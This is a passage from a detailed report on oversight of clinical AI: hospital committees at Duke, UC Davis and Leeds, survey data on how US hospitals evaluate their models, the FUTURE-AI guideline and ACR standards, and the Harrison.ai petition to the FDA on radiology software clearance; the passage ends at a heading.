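In silent evaluation, the model scores live patients but sends no alerts. The team could count how many alerts a ward would have received each day and how often a patient had no blood count in the first hour. A statistician can produce both numbers, but an experienced nurse is better placed to judge whether the ward could cope with that many alerts.

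The four health systems that introduced Epic's second version could not silently test both versions side by side, as Wong and colleagues would have liked, because their staff already depended on sepsis alerts. This is one disadvantage of introducing a tool before evaluating it. Another is that once alerts influence when doctors order cultures and antibiotics, they also influence the labels researchers use to judge the alerts.

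Before a tool reaches patients, its team has to satisfy a checkpoint. A draft of Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024) lists the evidence a team might supply:

- results from live data, including whether the tool works fairly across groups of patients
- a review of a small sample of patients' charts
- an assessment of the harm that false alarms and missed cases could do
- a plan for monitoring the tool, with criteria for updating or withdrawing it
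- training materials and a fact sheet for the staff who will use it

For imaging tools, the training has to cover quality checks. The committee may also require approval from a research ethics board first. The withdrawal criteria are probably the most valuable item, because it is easier to agree on what counts as failure before staff rely on a tool.

Effectiveness evaluation is a small-scale trial. A few emergency teams might use the sepsis alerts while the rest continued as before, and the committee would compare the two groups. It would need to check whether patients got antibiotics sooner and whether staff were dismissing the alerts unread. The Michigan figures suggest that a correct alert can still change nothing if the doctor has already acted.

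In general deployment, the whole hospital uses the tool and the team checks it regularly. *AEGIS*, a 2026 paper, describes Duke's monitoring as periodic human review with no specified method for detecting drift, meaning a change in patients or practice that can make a model less accurate. The paper proposes its own automatic system, so it may slightly understate Duke's monitoring. Duke's draft checklist includes data-quality measures and a monitoring schedule. Still, a model could become less accurate for months between reviews if no one was tracking its performance.

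Pencina and colleagues argued in *Nature Medicine* that repeated local tests, before and after release, should replace external validation as the standard, according to Duke Health's *Publications*. The four different thresholds for Epic's second version support their argument. But external studies found the problems with the first version, and they remain the only warning for a hospital that can't run its own tests.

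Researchers have studied the later phases less than the first. Gadhoumi and colleagues reviewed 35 studies of ways to reduce bias in health algorithms. All 35 belonged to the model development phase, and none had tested its method in a working clinic.

### How often committees refuse a tool

Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues (2022), in *A framework for the oversight and local deployment*, reported that Duke's committee had been adding models since January 2021 and was managing 52. That seems to be the latest public count. Duke has introduced many new tools since then, so the current number could be much higher.

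Duke also does not appear to have published any case in which the committee changed, delayed or refused a model. Duke AI Health's *Duke Authors Introduce Framework for Clinical Algorithm Oversight* describes the committee and its subcommittees giving feedback to the teams that present models, so some models have presumably changed as a result. Without examples, outsiders can't tell whether the feedback corrected serious faults or only improved the paperwork.

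Two other American committees have published more. *S.M.A.R.T. and S.A.F.E* (Williams, Callcut and colleagues, 2023) reports on 20 models that the committee at UC Davis Health in California had evaluated since March 2021. The committee approved 14, some of them on condition that a pilot succeeded, and sent 11 of the 14 to the hospital's data scientists to examine more closely. It declined to take one model further because the people it would affect did not agree on it, and withdrew another over doubts about whether its inputs were fair. The report does not explain what happened to the other four.

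*Governance of Clinical AI applications to facilitate safe and equitable deployment* (2022) reports that a committee at another large health system had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy. The paper uses "retirement" to mean withdrawing a tool that the hospital no longer needs, not removing one that made errors, so it reports no removals for poor performance.

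The number of tools a committee rejects is a crude measure of its influence. Developers who expect a review may drop or fix a bad model before the committee sees it, and hospital staff may not propose a tool they know would fail. But a committee that approves nearly everything could also be a formality. A public list of the changes each committee requested would help distinguish influential committees from formalities, and it need not reveal anything about patients.

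### A radiology board in Leeds

Leeds Teaching Hospitals, a large National Health Service trust in the north of England, has a board that meets monthly and covers only imaging software. Its members are radiologists, radiographers, clinical scientists, emergency and acute-medicine doctors, AI researchers, managers, and information technology and governance staff (Cairns, Riley and colleagues, 2026, *Establishing a framework for development, prioritization, and assessment of artificial intelligence technology*).

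A committee with radiographers has an advantage over a hospital-wide one like Duke's, whose published member list includes no one from imaging. A radiographer could have warned the COVID-19 developers about the two X-ray views, for example. The emergency doctors act on many of the scans.

The board also works with a group of ten patients and members of the public. The group has asked who owns patients' data and whether the hospital should share it with companies, and it helped make a public video about AI in healthcare. Cairns and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure the group's effect on individual decisions.

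Leeds uses a scoring matrix to choose which products to examine closely. The board scores each product on criteria such as performance, cost, legal compliance and ethics, then ranks the totals. The written scores also preserve the reasons for a decision after the people who made it have left. The team admits that some of the scoring is subjective, and it is still working on numerical standards for performance.

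The board's most useful asset may be its "sandbox", a test system separate from the one that clinicians use. It holds copies of the hospital's own images with patients' identities removed, and the hospital can run products from different companies on it before adopting any. Cairns and colleagues cite a study that found no peer-reviewed evidence for 64 of 100 radiology products with European certification. A hospital buying one of those 64 would have little evidence besides its own test.

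A second system is meant to monitor products in use for drift and for differences between groups of patients. The team was still installing it in 2026, starting with chest X-ray software, so most of the monitoring had not yet begun. Limited IT staff had slowed the work even where clinicians strongly supported it.

The Leeds and Duke arrangements are mostly similar, but Leeds gives more attention to choosing among commercial products, and Duke defines the stages between the first test and full use more clearly. Neither reports rejecting a product. Cairns and colleagues list faster deployment of approved tools among the board's benefits but give no figures for this or for errors prevented. The hospital also earns money from working with several companies whose products it evaluates, which gives it some reason to be lenient.

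### What American hospitals report

In the American Hospital Association's 2024 survey, 71% of hospitals used predictive AI built into their electronic records, up from 66% in 2023. Of the hospitals using it, 82% had evaluated at least some of their models for accuracy and 74% for bias, and 79% had checked models after introducing them. Two-thirds had a committee or task force responsible for evaluating predictive AI.

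A study in the journal *Health Affairs* gave much lower figures for 2023. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that 61% of hospitals using such models had evaluated them for accuracy on their own data, and 44% for bias. It would be easy to conclude that hospitals improved enormously in a year, but the association's own results for 2023 rule that out:

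| Hospitals that evaluated their models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy, at least some models | 80% | 82% |
| For accuracy, all or most models | 63% | 71% |
| For bias, at least some models | 73% | 74% |
| For bias, all or most models | 44% | 57% |

The *Health Affairs* researchers almost certainly used the same survey. Both sets of results cover just over 2,400 hospitals in 2023, and the uses they report for the models are very similar. The 61% and 44% are very close to the 2023 figures for hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models, so the difference probably comes from a stricter way of counting. The requirement that hospitals use their own data may also have lowered the figures. By the stricter count, hospitals made real progress between the two years, especially on bias.

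All of these figures probably make hospitals look better than they are. Only 51% of those invited in 2024 replied. The analysts adjusted for size, ownership and location, but could not adjust for the possibility that hospitals with better practices were more likely to reply. One person usually replies for the whole hospital, typically the chief information officer, who may not know what each department has done. In 2024, 15% of users did not know whether anyone had evaluated their models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had evaluated them for bias.

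"Predictive AI" in the survey also covers much more than diagnosis. It includes software that predicts missed appointments and software that simplifies billing, the fastest-growing use, so an evaluation of a billing tool counts towards the 82%.

A hospital can also have a committee that has little effect. The survey results do not show whether committees had ever stopped a tool, how often they met or whether clinicians sat on them. In addition, 74% of users named more than one body as accountable for evaluation. Sharing responsibility could add checks, or it could lead each body to assume that another has done the work.

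The continued use of Epic's first sepsis model is a reason for doubt. At least 100 organisations still had it in 2025, and some of them are presumably among the majority that report evaluating their models. They may have tested it and found that it worked acceptably on their patients, as it did at some sites, or found that it didn't and kept it anyway.

### What oversight costs

The main practical objection to committees is that many hospitals don't have the staff for one. Duke's has 14 senior people. If each spent only one hour a year on each of 52 models, that would take 728 hours, not counting the time of the analysts who prepare the evidence. Duke is a university with its own biostatisticians, while a rural hospital with 20 beds may have no statistician.

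Hussein, Zink and colleagues (2026), in *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model*, reviewed published frameworks for governing AI in healthcare and found that most suited large academic hospitals. Duke's was one of only two that covered all seven areas they looked for, which may also make it one of the hardest to copy. They propose five levels of oversight, so that small hospitals can aim for one they can manage. Their proposal is more realistic than recommending Duke's system to everyone, but they have not yet shown that hospitals at a higher level have safer tools.

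Hospitals with more resources are already more likely to use these tools. In 2024, 86% of hospitals belonging to a larger system used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent ones. The rate was 96% among hospitals with more than 400 beds and 59% among those with fewer than 100. Cost explains only part of the difference. Among hospitals that use the market-leading record system, 90% used predictive AI, compared with 50% of the rest, and a hospital that already has the software can add a model with little effort.

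These percentages measure the use of tools, not the quality of oversight. An independent hospital that passed over the first version of Epic's sepsis model might have been better off without it. But independent hospitals that do buy tools are less likely to check them. Fierce Healthcare reports that local evaluation was more common at hospitals that had higher profit margins, belonged to a system or built their own models. Paige Nong, who led the *Health Affairs* study, points out that poorer hospitals buy products "off the shelf" that may not suit their patients.

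Money would not entirely solve the problem for the smallest hospitals, because they have too few patients. If a hospital admits 1,000 people a year and 4% develop sepsis, it sees 40 cases. An estimate of sensitivity from 40 cases could easily be off by 15 percentage points. The hospital would need several years of records to choose a threshold with any confidence, and by then Epic might have released another version of the model.

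Hospitals can share some of the work of oversight. Every hospital in the country can use the results of one study of four health systems, which found that the second version of Epic's sepsis model was better than the first and that its scores meant different things in different places. A hospital system can run one committee for all its members, and professional societies can check some sites through accreditation. It is harder to share decisions about the alert threshold and who responds to alerts overnight. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation helps run a network that gives technical assistance on AI to providers in underserved communities. The network's first group had five health systems.

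## Professional standards: FUTURE-AI and the American College of Radiology

A rural hospital with no statistician can't easily write its own rules for testing diagnostic software, but it can follow a professional body's rules. Since 2021, several expert groups have tried to supply such rules, some as broad principles and others as lists of things an inspector could ask to see.

### How 117 experts reached agreement

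*FUTURE-AI* (Lekadir, Frangi and colleagues, 2025) sets out 30 recommendations for building and using AI in healthcare. A consortium of 117 members from 50 countries agreed on them. Most of the recommendations come under six principles, whose initials spell FUTURE. The failures in the last column of the table come from the cases described earlier.

| Principle | What it covers | A failure of this kind |
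|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Equal treatment of different groups of patients | A program that used cost as a measure of need passed over sick Black patients |
| Universality | Working in other hospitals and with other systems | The Adelaide hip model missed a quarter of the fractures at Stanford |
| Traceability | Monitoring, auditing and accountability | Hospitals kept Epic's first sepsis model for years after outside tests went badly |
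| Usability | Suiting the people who use the tool | Software in Thai clinics rejected a fifth of the nurses' photographs |
| Robustness | Reliability when the inputs vary | COVID-19 detectors reacted to the letters printed on X-rays |
| Explainability | Letting users understand the output | Some doctors didn't know that Watson's advice came from one hospital |

The consortium spent two years on a modified Delphi process, in which a group votes and comments on written statements, the organisers revise them, and the group responds again. Six teams of three, all from European projects on medical imaging, drafted 55 recommendations. An enlarged group of 72 then rated each one on a five-point scale from "absolutely essential" to "not important at all". Recommendations with more than 90% agreement went forward for discussion. The organisers merged some of the others and dropped those that drew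 a lot of criticism, which left 22. Later rounds widened the scope from imaging to all of healthcare and brought the total to 30, including a "general" group on matters such as privacy and regulation.

Recommendations that named a specific method tended to draw the most criticism. This is understandable, since a method that suits X-rays may not suit genetic data, but as a result the voting tended to remove the recommendations that would have been easiest to check. The organisers also settled several disputes mainly by changing the wording, which can produce a sentence that people accept for different reasons. One dispute was whether developers should evaluate a tool at many hospitals or at the one that will use it. Duke's researchers and those who favour external validation also disagree on this.

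Some of the recommendations are still concrete enough to audit. One is to train models on representative data. The draft had called for "diverse, heterogeneous data", but many of the experts thought "representative" described the aim better. An auditor can compare the ages, scanners and stages of disease in the training data with those in the clinic, which would have exposed the COVID-19 detectors that learned from small children's X-rays. Another is to involve the people affected by a tool. An auditor can ask who attended, when, and what the developers changed afterwards. Two of the drafting teams also independently proposed that developers report any bias they find. An auditor can easily check for such a report, but a developer who never looked for bias has nothing to report. In each case the auditor still has to decide how much is enough, because a principle written for all of healthcare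 can't set a threshold for a specific use such as reading hip X-rays.

Eighteen clinicians, data scientists and computer engineers wrote the first draft. The consortium later added ethicists, social scientists, lawyers and people from industry, choosing many of them to fill gaps in expertise or geography. Lekadir and colleagues mention patient advocates among the 44 newcomers who gave their views in the sixth round, when the list of 30 recommendations already existed. When these newcomers did not clearly agree with a recommendation, it was usually because they had misunderstood it or found it unclear.

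A consensus like this can show that people with different training find a practice sensible and read the text in the same way, but not that tools built according to the guideline harm fewer patients. Radiologists' agreed method of grading arthritic knees, for example, left most of the racial gap in pain unexplained. Finding out whether the guideline works would require comparing tools whose developers followed it with tools whose developers did not.

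### From advice to a checklist

The American College of Radiology (ACR) has more than 40,000 members and is the main professional body for radiologists in the United States. It has gone further than most groups in turning advice into standards that a department can be asked to show it meets. Its programmes cover a tool from the first idea to daily use.

The earliest of the American College of Radiology's AI programs, Define-AI, is a directory of tasks that radiologists think software should do, written in a structured form for developers. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology* (Brady, Allen and colleagues, 2024), a joint statement by five radiology societies, recommends it as a starting point. The societies say developers commonly build what the available data allow and give too little thought to what clinics need.

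AI Central is a searchable catalogue of imaging products that the US regulator has cleared. The American College of Radiology recently added a calculator to it that predicts a product's errors from how common the disease is among a practice's own patients. A buyer who sees only the manufacturer's figures could easily underestimate the share of alarms that are false in a clinic where the disease is rare.

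In June 2024 the American College of Radiology launched ARCH-AI, which recognises departments that manage AI well. The College's *ARCH-AI Site Attestation Information* requires a site to have a governance group with at least a clinical champion and a technical lead. The site must also keep a list of the models in use, have local experts test each model on local data, and monitor performance afterwards. Sites themselves attest that they meet these requirements. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* reports that 22 health systems with 965 facilities had joined.

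In May 2026 the American College of Radiology's Council approved more demanding criteria in a "practice parameter", the College's term for formal guidance, written with the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). Under the text put to the Council, the *ACR-SIIM Practice Parameter for Imaging Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, members of a department's governance group must be impartial about the tool they are reviewing. The developer takes no part in the discussion, and a radiologist who asks for a tool should step aside when the group decides on it. Duke's committee includes the director of an institute that develops many of Duke's tools, so it might need to adjust its procedures to meet these rules.

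An undated and apparently earlier draft from the American College of Radiology asked only for "a monitoring mechanism" and had no stop rules. The Council's version calls for regular reports on accuracy, calibration, drift and performance in subgroups. It also calls for practices to decide in advance who has the authority to take a tool offline, and to consider stop rules, for example if radiologists keep overriding the tool on children's scans.

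In Canada, the College of Physicians and Surgeons of British Columbia has also set rules in its *Accreditation Standards* (2026), which take effect in January 2027.

| | ARCH-AI | ACR practice parameter | British Columbia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight group | At least a clinical champion and a technical lead | At least one imaging physician, plus other professions | Committee of users, physicists, AI experts, lawyers and risk managers |
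| Testing before use | Local experts use local data | The same, against measures agreed beforehand | According to the manufacturer's instructions and current guidance |
| Monitoring | A mechanism of the site's choice | Regular reports, including on subgroups | Yearly review of missed and excess diagnoses, bias and staff feedback |
| Stopping a tool | A policy for retiring models | Named authority and suggested stop rules | No specific rule |
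| Who checks | The site itself | Nobody, unless a site seeks recognition or accreditation | The accreditation programme |

The practice parameter is voluntary. The College calls its parameters educational and warns against treating them as a legal standard of care. According to the American College of Radiology's *Practice Parameters and Technical Standards Development and Revision Handbook*, parameters should be achievable for small and rural practices. The AI parameter therefore lets one person fill several roles and lets a practice get expertise from a regional group or the vendor. A small practice might have no other option, but relying on the vendor is in tension with the rule on impartiality.

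### Accreditation from 2027

Accreditation adds an outside reviewer. Radiology Business' *American College of Radiology to launch AI accreditation program* explains that the College has accredited radiation oncology since 1966 and mammography since 1987, using expert reviewers from the profession. The College must publish a practice parameter before it can accredit anything, so the AI programme came after the parameter. It expects to retire ARCH-AI once accreditation is running.

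The College announced the programme on 1 December 2026 and will begin with ten pilot sites in early 2027. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), the programme will assess governance, security and privacy, technical integration, local testing, staff training and continuous monitoring. It will also cover some AI that the regulator does not treat as a medical device.

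The announcement's description of this as the world's first accreditation programme for radiology facilities using AI holds only if general programmes are excluded. The College of Physicians and Surgeons of British Columbia's *Accreditation Standards* (2025), part of a general programme for diagnostic facilities, already included a list of the AI tools in use from June 2025.

It is unclear how much weight the reviewers will give to a tool's accuracy. The practice parameter sets no minimum accuracy and leaves each practice to choose its own measures. If the reviewers follow it closely, a department could pass with a mediocre tool as long as it had tested the tool and recorded the result. No site has yet gone through the process, so nobody knows how many would fail, or whether accredited departments notice faults sooner than others. The details may also change, since the College was still developing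 the programme in June, according to AuntMinnie's *SIIM*. It expected to seek its Council's approval in spring 2027, which could be after the pilots begin.

### A registry that compares hospitals

The College's registry, Assess-AI, measures how tools perform. Participating sites send in the software's results, the radiologists' reports, details of the scan and scanner, and anonymised facts about the patient. A language model extracts a label, such as "bleeding in the brain", from each report. The registry then calculates concordance, which is how often the software's output agrees with the report. The American College of Radiology (2026) lists 12 findings that the registry covers, including brain haemorrhage, collapsed lung, neck fracture and bone age.

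The College gives sites reports, updated monthly, that compare their results with a national benchmark and with similar facilities. Sites can also look up the individual cases in which the software and the radiologist disagreed. This is an advance on what most hospitals can do alone. A small hospital has too few cases to judge its tool from its own data, but it can see from the reports that its agreement rate has fallen while other sites' rates have stayed the same.

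Concordance is a weaker measure than accuracy because its labels come from written reports, as they do in the public chest X-ray collections. Modern language models probably extract labels better than the software of 2017 did, but they can't extract what the radiologist didn't write. The overall agreement rate can also look high when a finding is rare. If 3% of head scan reports describe bleeding, a tool that never flags bleeding would agree with the other 97%. Sites therefore need separate agreement rates for positive and negative reports.

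The comparison is also partly circular, because a radiologist who sees the software's output before writing the report may adopt its mistake, and the registry would record that as agreement. Automation bias of this kind would raise the concordance rate while making patient care worse.

Nina Kottler, a radiologist and the chief medical AI officer of Mosaic Clinical Technologies, proposes a partial remedy in an interview with Hall (2026), *Emerging Insights on Generative AI in Radiology, Clinical Governance and Post-Deployment Monitoring*. Software would compare all the reports with the AI's results, and a radiologist would then reread a sample of both the matching and the conflicting cases. This uses scarce time well, but it works much better for the conflicts. For example, the tool and the reports might agree that, of 10,000 head scans, 400 show bleeding and 9,200 do not. If a radiologist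 rereads 300 of the 9,200 and finds no missed bleeds, that result is still statistically compatible with a miss rate of up to about 1%, or 92 missed bleeds. The true number is probably far smaller, but the sample is too small to show it.

The College's announcement of its journal article on Assess-AI describes the registry's design and gives no performance figures for any product. The registry is still small. AuntMinnie reports that 26 health systems with 171 facilities had enrolled by June 2026. Registering for Assess-AI is one of the ARCH-AI criteria, and ARCH-AI had already recognised systems with 965 facilities. Unless the two programmes count facilities differently, more than four-fifths of the recognised ones were not yet in the registry. ARCH-AI recognition relies on sites' own statements, which are much easier to provide than a regular supply of data.

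### Judging reports that software drafts

Most tools in the registry do one task, such as checking for a collapsed lung. Newer general-purpose models, often called foundation models, analyze a whole scan and draft the report, which a radiologist edits and signs. Kottler told Hall that across eight million reports, the drafts made radiologists about 20% more efficient on CT scans and 31% on X-rays. Those figures come from her own group and don't show whether radiologists saved time by typing less or by looking at the scans less carefully.

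A draft report is hard to score because it can contain a dozen statements, and an error in any of them may be trivial or fatal. The College helped found the Healthcare AI Challenge to address this. On its platform, radiologists try out report-drafting models and grade their performance on reports and other common radiology tasks. The organisers withhold the test images from the public to keep models from training on them, which was a risk with the merged COVID-19 collections.

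Having radiologists grade every draft is slow, so other researchers have tried using language models as judges. Corbeil and Ben Abacha (2026), of Microsoft, found that carefully chosen general-purpose models evaluate radiology reports well across different types of scan. The models' scores broadly followed those of experts, but the automated measures tended to miscount some kinds of error, including omissions. Omissions are a serious weakness because a radiologist can check a described tumour against the scan and delete it if it isn't there, but nothing in the draft prompts a second look for a tumour it leaves out.

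Models that learn from scans and ordinary reports don't need radiologists to label each image. For some tasks, they need almost no radiologists for testing either, because biopsies and later scans can show whether a mammogram showed cancer. But a biopsy can't show whether a draft report mentioned everything that mattered to the doctor who ordered the scan. Training without labels also doesn't remove shortcuts. MedCLIP, which learned from report text, still did slightly better on patients with chest drains. Even the evidence for automated judges comes from comparing them with experts' ratings. As the judges improve, radiologists can probably do less of the grading and spend more of their time checking how well the judges catch omissions.

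The College plans to add automated assessment of drafting models to Assess-AI. The circularity would be worse for these models, because the signed report begins as the model's draft. If the draft leaves out a small fracture and the radiologist doesn't notice, the draft and the signed report will match. A registry could avoid this by having some radiologists write their reports without seeing the draft, but they would lose the time the software was supposed to save.

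### Who gains from the rules

The people best qualified to judge radiology software often stand to gain or lose from it. Radiologists earn their living by reading scans, so a rule that keeps a physician in charge of every reading also protects their income. The College's draft parameter defined a "qualified end-user" as a licensed practitioner who could interpret the images without the software. The text put to the Council requires a licensed physician and cites the College's own model wording for legislators. It also recommends that only qualified end-users use AI tools. Under a similar rule for eye screening, IDx-DR could hardly have entered primary care practices, because their doctors don't normally grade retinal photographs.

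A reasonable clinical defence of the definition is that someone who can't read the scan can't tell when the software is wrong. The mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues only partly supports this, because experience reduced automation bias without removing it. The College has also argued publicly for its members' view, including in comments on a 2025 petition to the US regulator about radiology software.

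Brady and colleagues acknowledge that conflicts of interest may arise when radiologists or health systems are involved with companies that sell AI. Kottler is one of the 13 people on the parameter's writing committee, and her company has an interest in how departments govern AI. That does not show that the text favours anyone, and people who use these tools at scale are likely to know where they fail. But all 13 writers were medical doctors, although under the parameter, departments should include physicists, technologists, data scientists and lawyers. A larger committee that reconciled the comments included some people with other training.

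The College writes the standard, runs a registry that the standard gives as an example of where to send data, and will decide which departments pass.

In August 2026, 12 US health systems formed the Diagnostic AI Consortium with Aidoc, which sells diagnostic software. Imaging Technology News' *Healthcare Systems, Aidoc Create Diagnostic AI Consortium* (2026) reports that the members, which include Mount Sinai, Northwell and Cedars-Sinai, care for nearly 20 million patients a year. They aim to make diagnosis safer and faster and to share what they learn about evidence and governance. The risk is that a company selling these tools will help decide what counts as good evidence. Watson for Oncology is a discouraging precedent, because few studies of its agreement with doctors were independent.

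The objection is serious, but it doesn't justify excluding everyone with a stake in radiology. A panel without such people would probably have missed the chest drains. Radiologists have also sometimes worked against their apparent interest, as when a breast radiologist led the Swedish trial that cut mammogram readings by almost half. A profession short of staff may welcome automation more than outsiders expect.

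There is also good reason to involve the vendor, because Aidoc knows when it has changed its software and can correct faults that hospitals cannot. Twelve large hospital systems together will also see rare failures that a single hospital would attribute to chance.

People with a stake in the results do less damage when they don't control them. The consortium could agree on its targets beforehand and leave the data with an outside firm, as IDx did for its eye-screening trial. A member hospital that follows the College's parameter would also have to keep Aidoc out of its discussions about whether to deploy Aidoc's products. The College could publish Assess-AI's agreement rates for each product, so that outsiders could compare what the consortium reports with results from hospitals that have no partnership with the seller.

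## The US regulator: the 2026 decision on radiology software

The FDA must review most diagnostic imaging software before a company can sell it in the United States, whereas radiology departments can ignore the College's practice parameter. In October 2025 Harrison.ai, which makes the Annalise chest X-ray software, asked the FDA to waive that review for further products from companies that had already passed it once. The FDA refused on 1 April 2026, and its reasons are relevant to whether each new tool needs its own expert examination before release.

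### How imaging software reaches the market

US law sorts medical devices into three classes. According to the FDA's Federal Register notice about the petition (2025), general rules, such as registering the product, are enough for class I. Class II devices also need "special controls", requirements written for one type of device, such as a particular kind of test. Class III covers devices that support life or could pose an unreasonable risk, if regulators know too little to write adequate special controls for them. These need premarket approval, the most demanding route.

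Most imaging software is in class II and reaches the market through 510(k) clearance, which requires the company to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a device already legally on sale. If no such device exists, the company can use the De Novo route, as IDx did for its eye-screening software. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, 1,376 of the 1,430 AI devices authorised between 1995 and 2025 (96%) went through 510(k).

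Detection software used to face the stricter route. AuntMinnie's *FDA moves to reclassify CAD software to class II* reports that the FDA began to treat diagnostic software for breast images as class II in 2017, and in 2018 proposed the same for software that marks suspicious areas on scans. The agency argued that reader studies could control the risk of false alarms and missed disease. In these studies, doctors judge the same cases with and without the software, and the company has to show that they do better with it.

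The stricter route was no guarantee of benefit, as the first breast-screening software had shown.

### How often the FDA asks outside experts

FDA staff, including physicians, statisticians and engineers, carry out 510(k) reviews. The agency can also call an advisory panel of outside specialists, whose advice it doesn't have to follow. It has mostly called panels to consider new kinds of high-risk devices or general questions about testing.

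At least five panel meetings between 2004 and 2025 dealt with software of this kind. The February 2004 agenda on FDA's *Radiological Devices Panel of the Medical Devices Advisory Committee* page included a vote on software that finds nodules in CT scans of the lung. This was the only one of the five meetings at which a panel considered a particular product. The same panel discussed detection and diagnosis software in general in March 2008, according to an FDA notice (2008), and met again in November 2009. A newer body, the Digital Health Advisory Committee, held the other two meetings. FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting* (2024) records its first, on devices that use generative AI, meaning software that produces new text or images. Its November 2025 meeting was about generative AI for mental health, which does not involve imaging.

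The Gray Sheet's *FDA Panel Backs Testing Of Concurrent And Sequential Mammography CAD* reports that the radiology panel wanted companies to test breast-imaging software in two ways, with the software's marks visible from the start and with the marks appearing only after the radiologist had read the image alone. Later research found that this difference matters. The Gray Sheet's *No Clinical Data Needed For Some Computer-Aided Detection Devices* reports that the panel also concluded that some new or modified detection tools might not need clinical performance studies.

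AuntMinnie reports that the FDA's "Radiology panel" accounted for 1,094 of the 1,430 authorised AI devices, but a panel in that count is a category of medical specialty, and no committee met to discuss those products. Once detection software moved into class II, FDA staff could clear a new product by comparing it with an old one, and they had little reason to consult outsiders. For almost every diagnostic model on sale in the United States, the expert review before release was done by the FDA's own employees and whatever specialists the company had hired.

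### What Harrison.ai asked for

The petition covered four types of radiology software. Carey's *Petition to U.S. FDA proposes alternative pathway for radiology AI* sets out which earlier clearance would have qualified a company for each type.

| Type | What the software does | Earlier clearance needed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Marks suspicious areas on a scan | Any detection, diagnosis or combined tool |
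| Diagnosis | Scores a suspicious area that the doctor has picked out | Any detection, diagnosis or combined tool |
| Combined | Marks areas and scores them | Any detection, diagnosis or combined tool |
| Triage | Alerts staff to scans that may be urgent | A triage tool |

A company with clearance for a program that marks collapsed lungs on X-rays could therefore have released one that scores breast lumps without asking the FDA. In return, it would have had to monitor the product after release, let customers export the results, and put the instructions inside the software. It could have sold the product only to sites that trained their staff on it and whose main users could read the scans unaided. The existing special controls, inspections and recalls would still have applied. Harrison.ai's announcement, *Harrison.ai Submits FDA Petition to Increase US Access to Innovative Radiology AI*,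 estimated that the affected categories made up about 15% of the clearances on the FDA's list of AI devices.

The law gave the FDA 180 days to answer the petition. If the FDA had missed that deadline, the petition would have counted as granted, and the exemption would have begun in the second half of April 2026.

### The case for the exemption

In *Closing the AI Innovation Gap*, a post on its website, Harrison.ai argues that the United States could be short of up to 42,000 radiologists by 2033 and that X-rays taken at night in rural hospitals may wait a long time for a reader. The company says software that checks a chest X-ray for more than 100 findings is already in use in other countries, while its nine US clearances cover 13 findings on chest X-rays and brain scans.

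The gap exists partly because reader studies are expensive. If 15 radiologists each read 300 X-rays, once with the software and once without, those 9,000 readings might establish that the software helps with a single finding. A study of 100 findings wouldn't need 100 times as many readings, since one X-ray can show several findings, but it would need enough cases of each rare one. Some companies seem to respond by selling software that detects fewer findings. Harrison.ai notes that the FDA counts withdrawn and rejected applications but does not systematically count the findings that companies drop, so nobody knows how many findings are left out of the software available to American doctors.

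Radiology Business' *Radiology artificial intelligence firm asks FDA to exempt certain devices* quotes comments to the FDA from two other vendors that supported the petition. Lunit argued that repeating the process for each new type of lesion adds little safety when the manufacturer is experienced. Quibim argued that the FDA's approach has produced a market of tools that each look for one finding, although radiologists look at the whole image.

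This is a serious argument, because a missed lung cancer harms a patient whether the cause is bad software or a lack of software. But being on sale abroad is little indication of how well a tool works, since most of the European-certified products in the study that the Leeds board cites had no peer-reviewed evidence. Harrison.ai also reports that its software has processed more than 16 million studies with no serious incidents, but this is weaker evidence than it sounds because missed findings tend to go unreported.

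The ordinary route has also proved broader than the petition implied. In 2026 the FDA cleared a triage tool for seven urgent abdominal conditions, five of them for the first time in the United States, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage*. The tool still covers far fewer than 100 conditions.

### What the radiologists wanted

The American College of Radiology (2026) sent its comments on 24 February, after asking its members for their views. It listed their worries and proposed ten conditions in case the FDA granted the petition, but it did not ask the FDA to reject it.

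Members' main practical worry was that hospitals and radiology practices would have to check the software themselves. American insurers make no dedicated payment for testing a tool locally or monitoring it afterwards. A large university hospital could cover the cost, but small practices would have to rely on the manufacturer's claims. Members also feared that many new products would arrive at once, faster than the FDA could find and correct problems, and that companies might seek an easy clearance just to qualify for the exemption.

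Several of the College's conditions would have changed the proposal a good deal:

| | Petition | College's condition |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier clearance | One tool of a broadly similar kind | The same type of tool, with comparable technology and a related kind of scan |
| Public information | Instructions inside the software | A public summary of the product, its monitoring plan and the results |
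| Monitoring | The company's own plan | An independent national registry that every customer site must join |
| Inspection | As for other devices | Random and targeted audits of the monitoring |

The condition on earlier clearances is the most useful because it defines which experience carries over. The College would have let a company's clearance for chest CT software cover abdominal CT software, but it would not have let a clearance for flat chest X-rays cover three-dimensional chest CT. A clearance for a narrow detector would not have covered a product based on a general-purpose foundation model unless the new product did a similar narrow task.

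The registry condition is sound in principle, but it has two problems in practice. The College named its own registry, Assess-AI, as an example, so it stood to gain from the requirement. Because the registry is still small, the condition would also have given exempted products a very limited market, at least at first.

The College made one surprising concession. It suggested that the FDA could rely on the software's accuracy when tested alone, and stop requiring proof that it improves doctors' readings, if only doctors who can read scans unaided may use it. Harrison.ai asks for something similar in its post. The early breast-screening programs also did well when tested alone, which is a good reason to hesitate. Such a test would also miss automation bias.

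The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2026) opposed the petition outright, though it agreed that the rules are poorly suited to software that changes. Its strongest point was that these tools can fail without anyone noticing, because a program that overlooks a tumour produces a normal-looking result, whereas a broken scanner is obvious. It also argued that success with one product doesn't predict success with another, because the patients, images and typical errors all differ.

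The comments did not divide neatly between doctors and companies. RevealDx, a vendor that had won a clearance that month, urged the FDA to reject the whole petition and called such exemptions for diagnostic products potentially dangerous. It may well be right, but having just paid for a clearance, it also has a commercial reason to want its rivals to do the same. A patients' group and the Coalition for Health AI, whose members include more than 200 health systems, also opposed the petition.

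### Why the FDA refused

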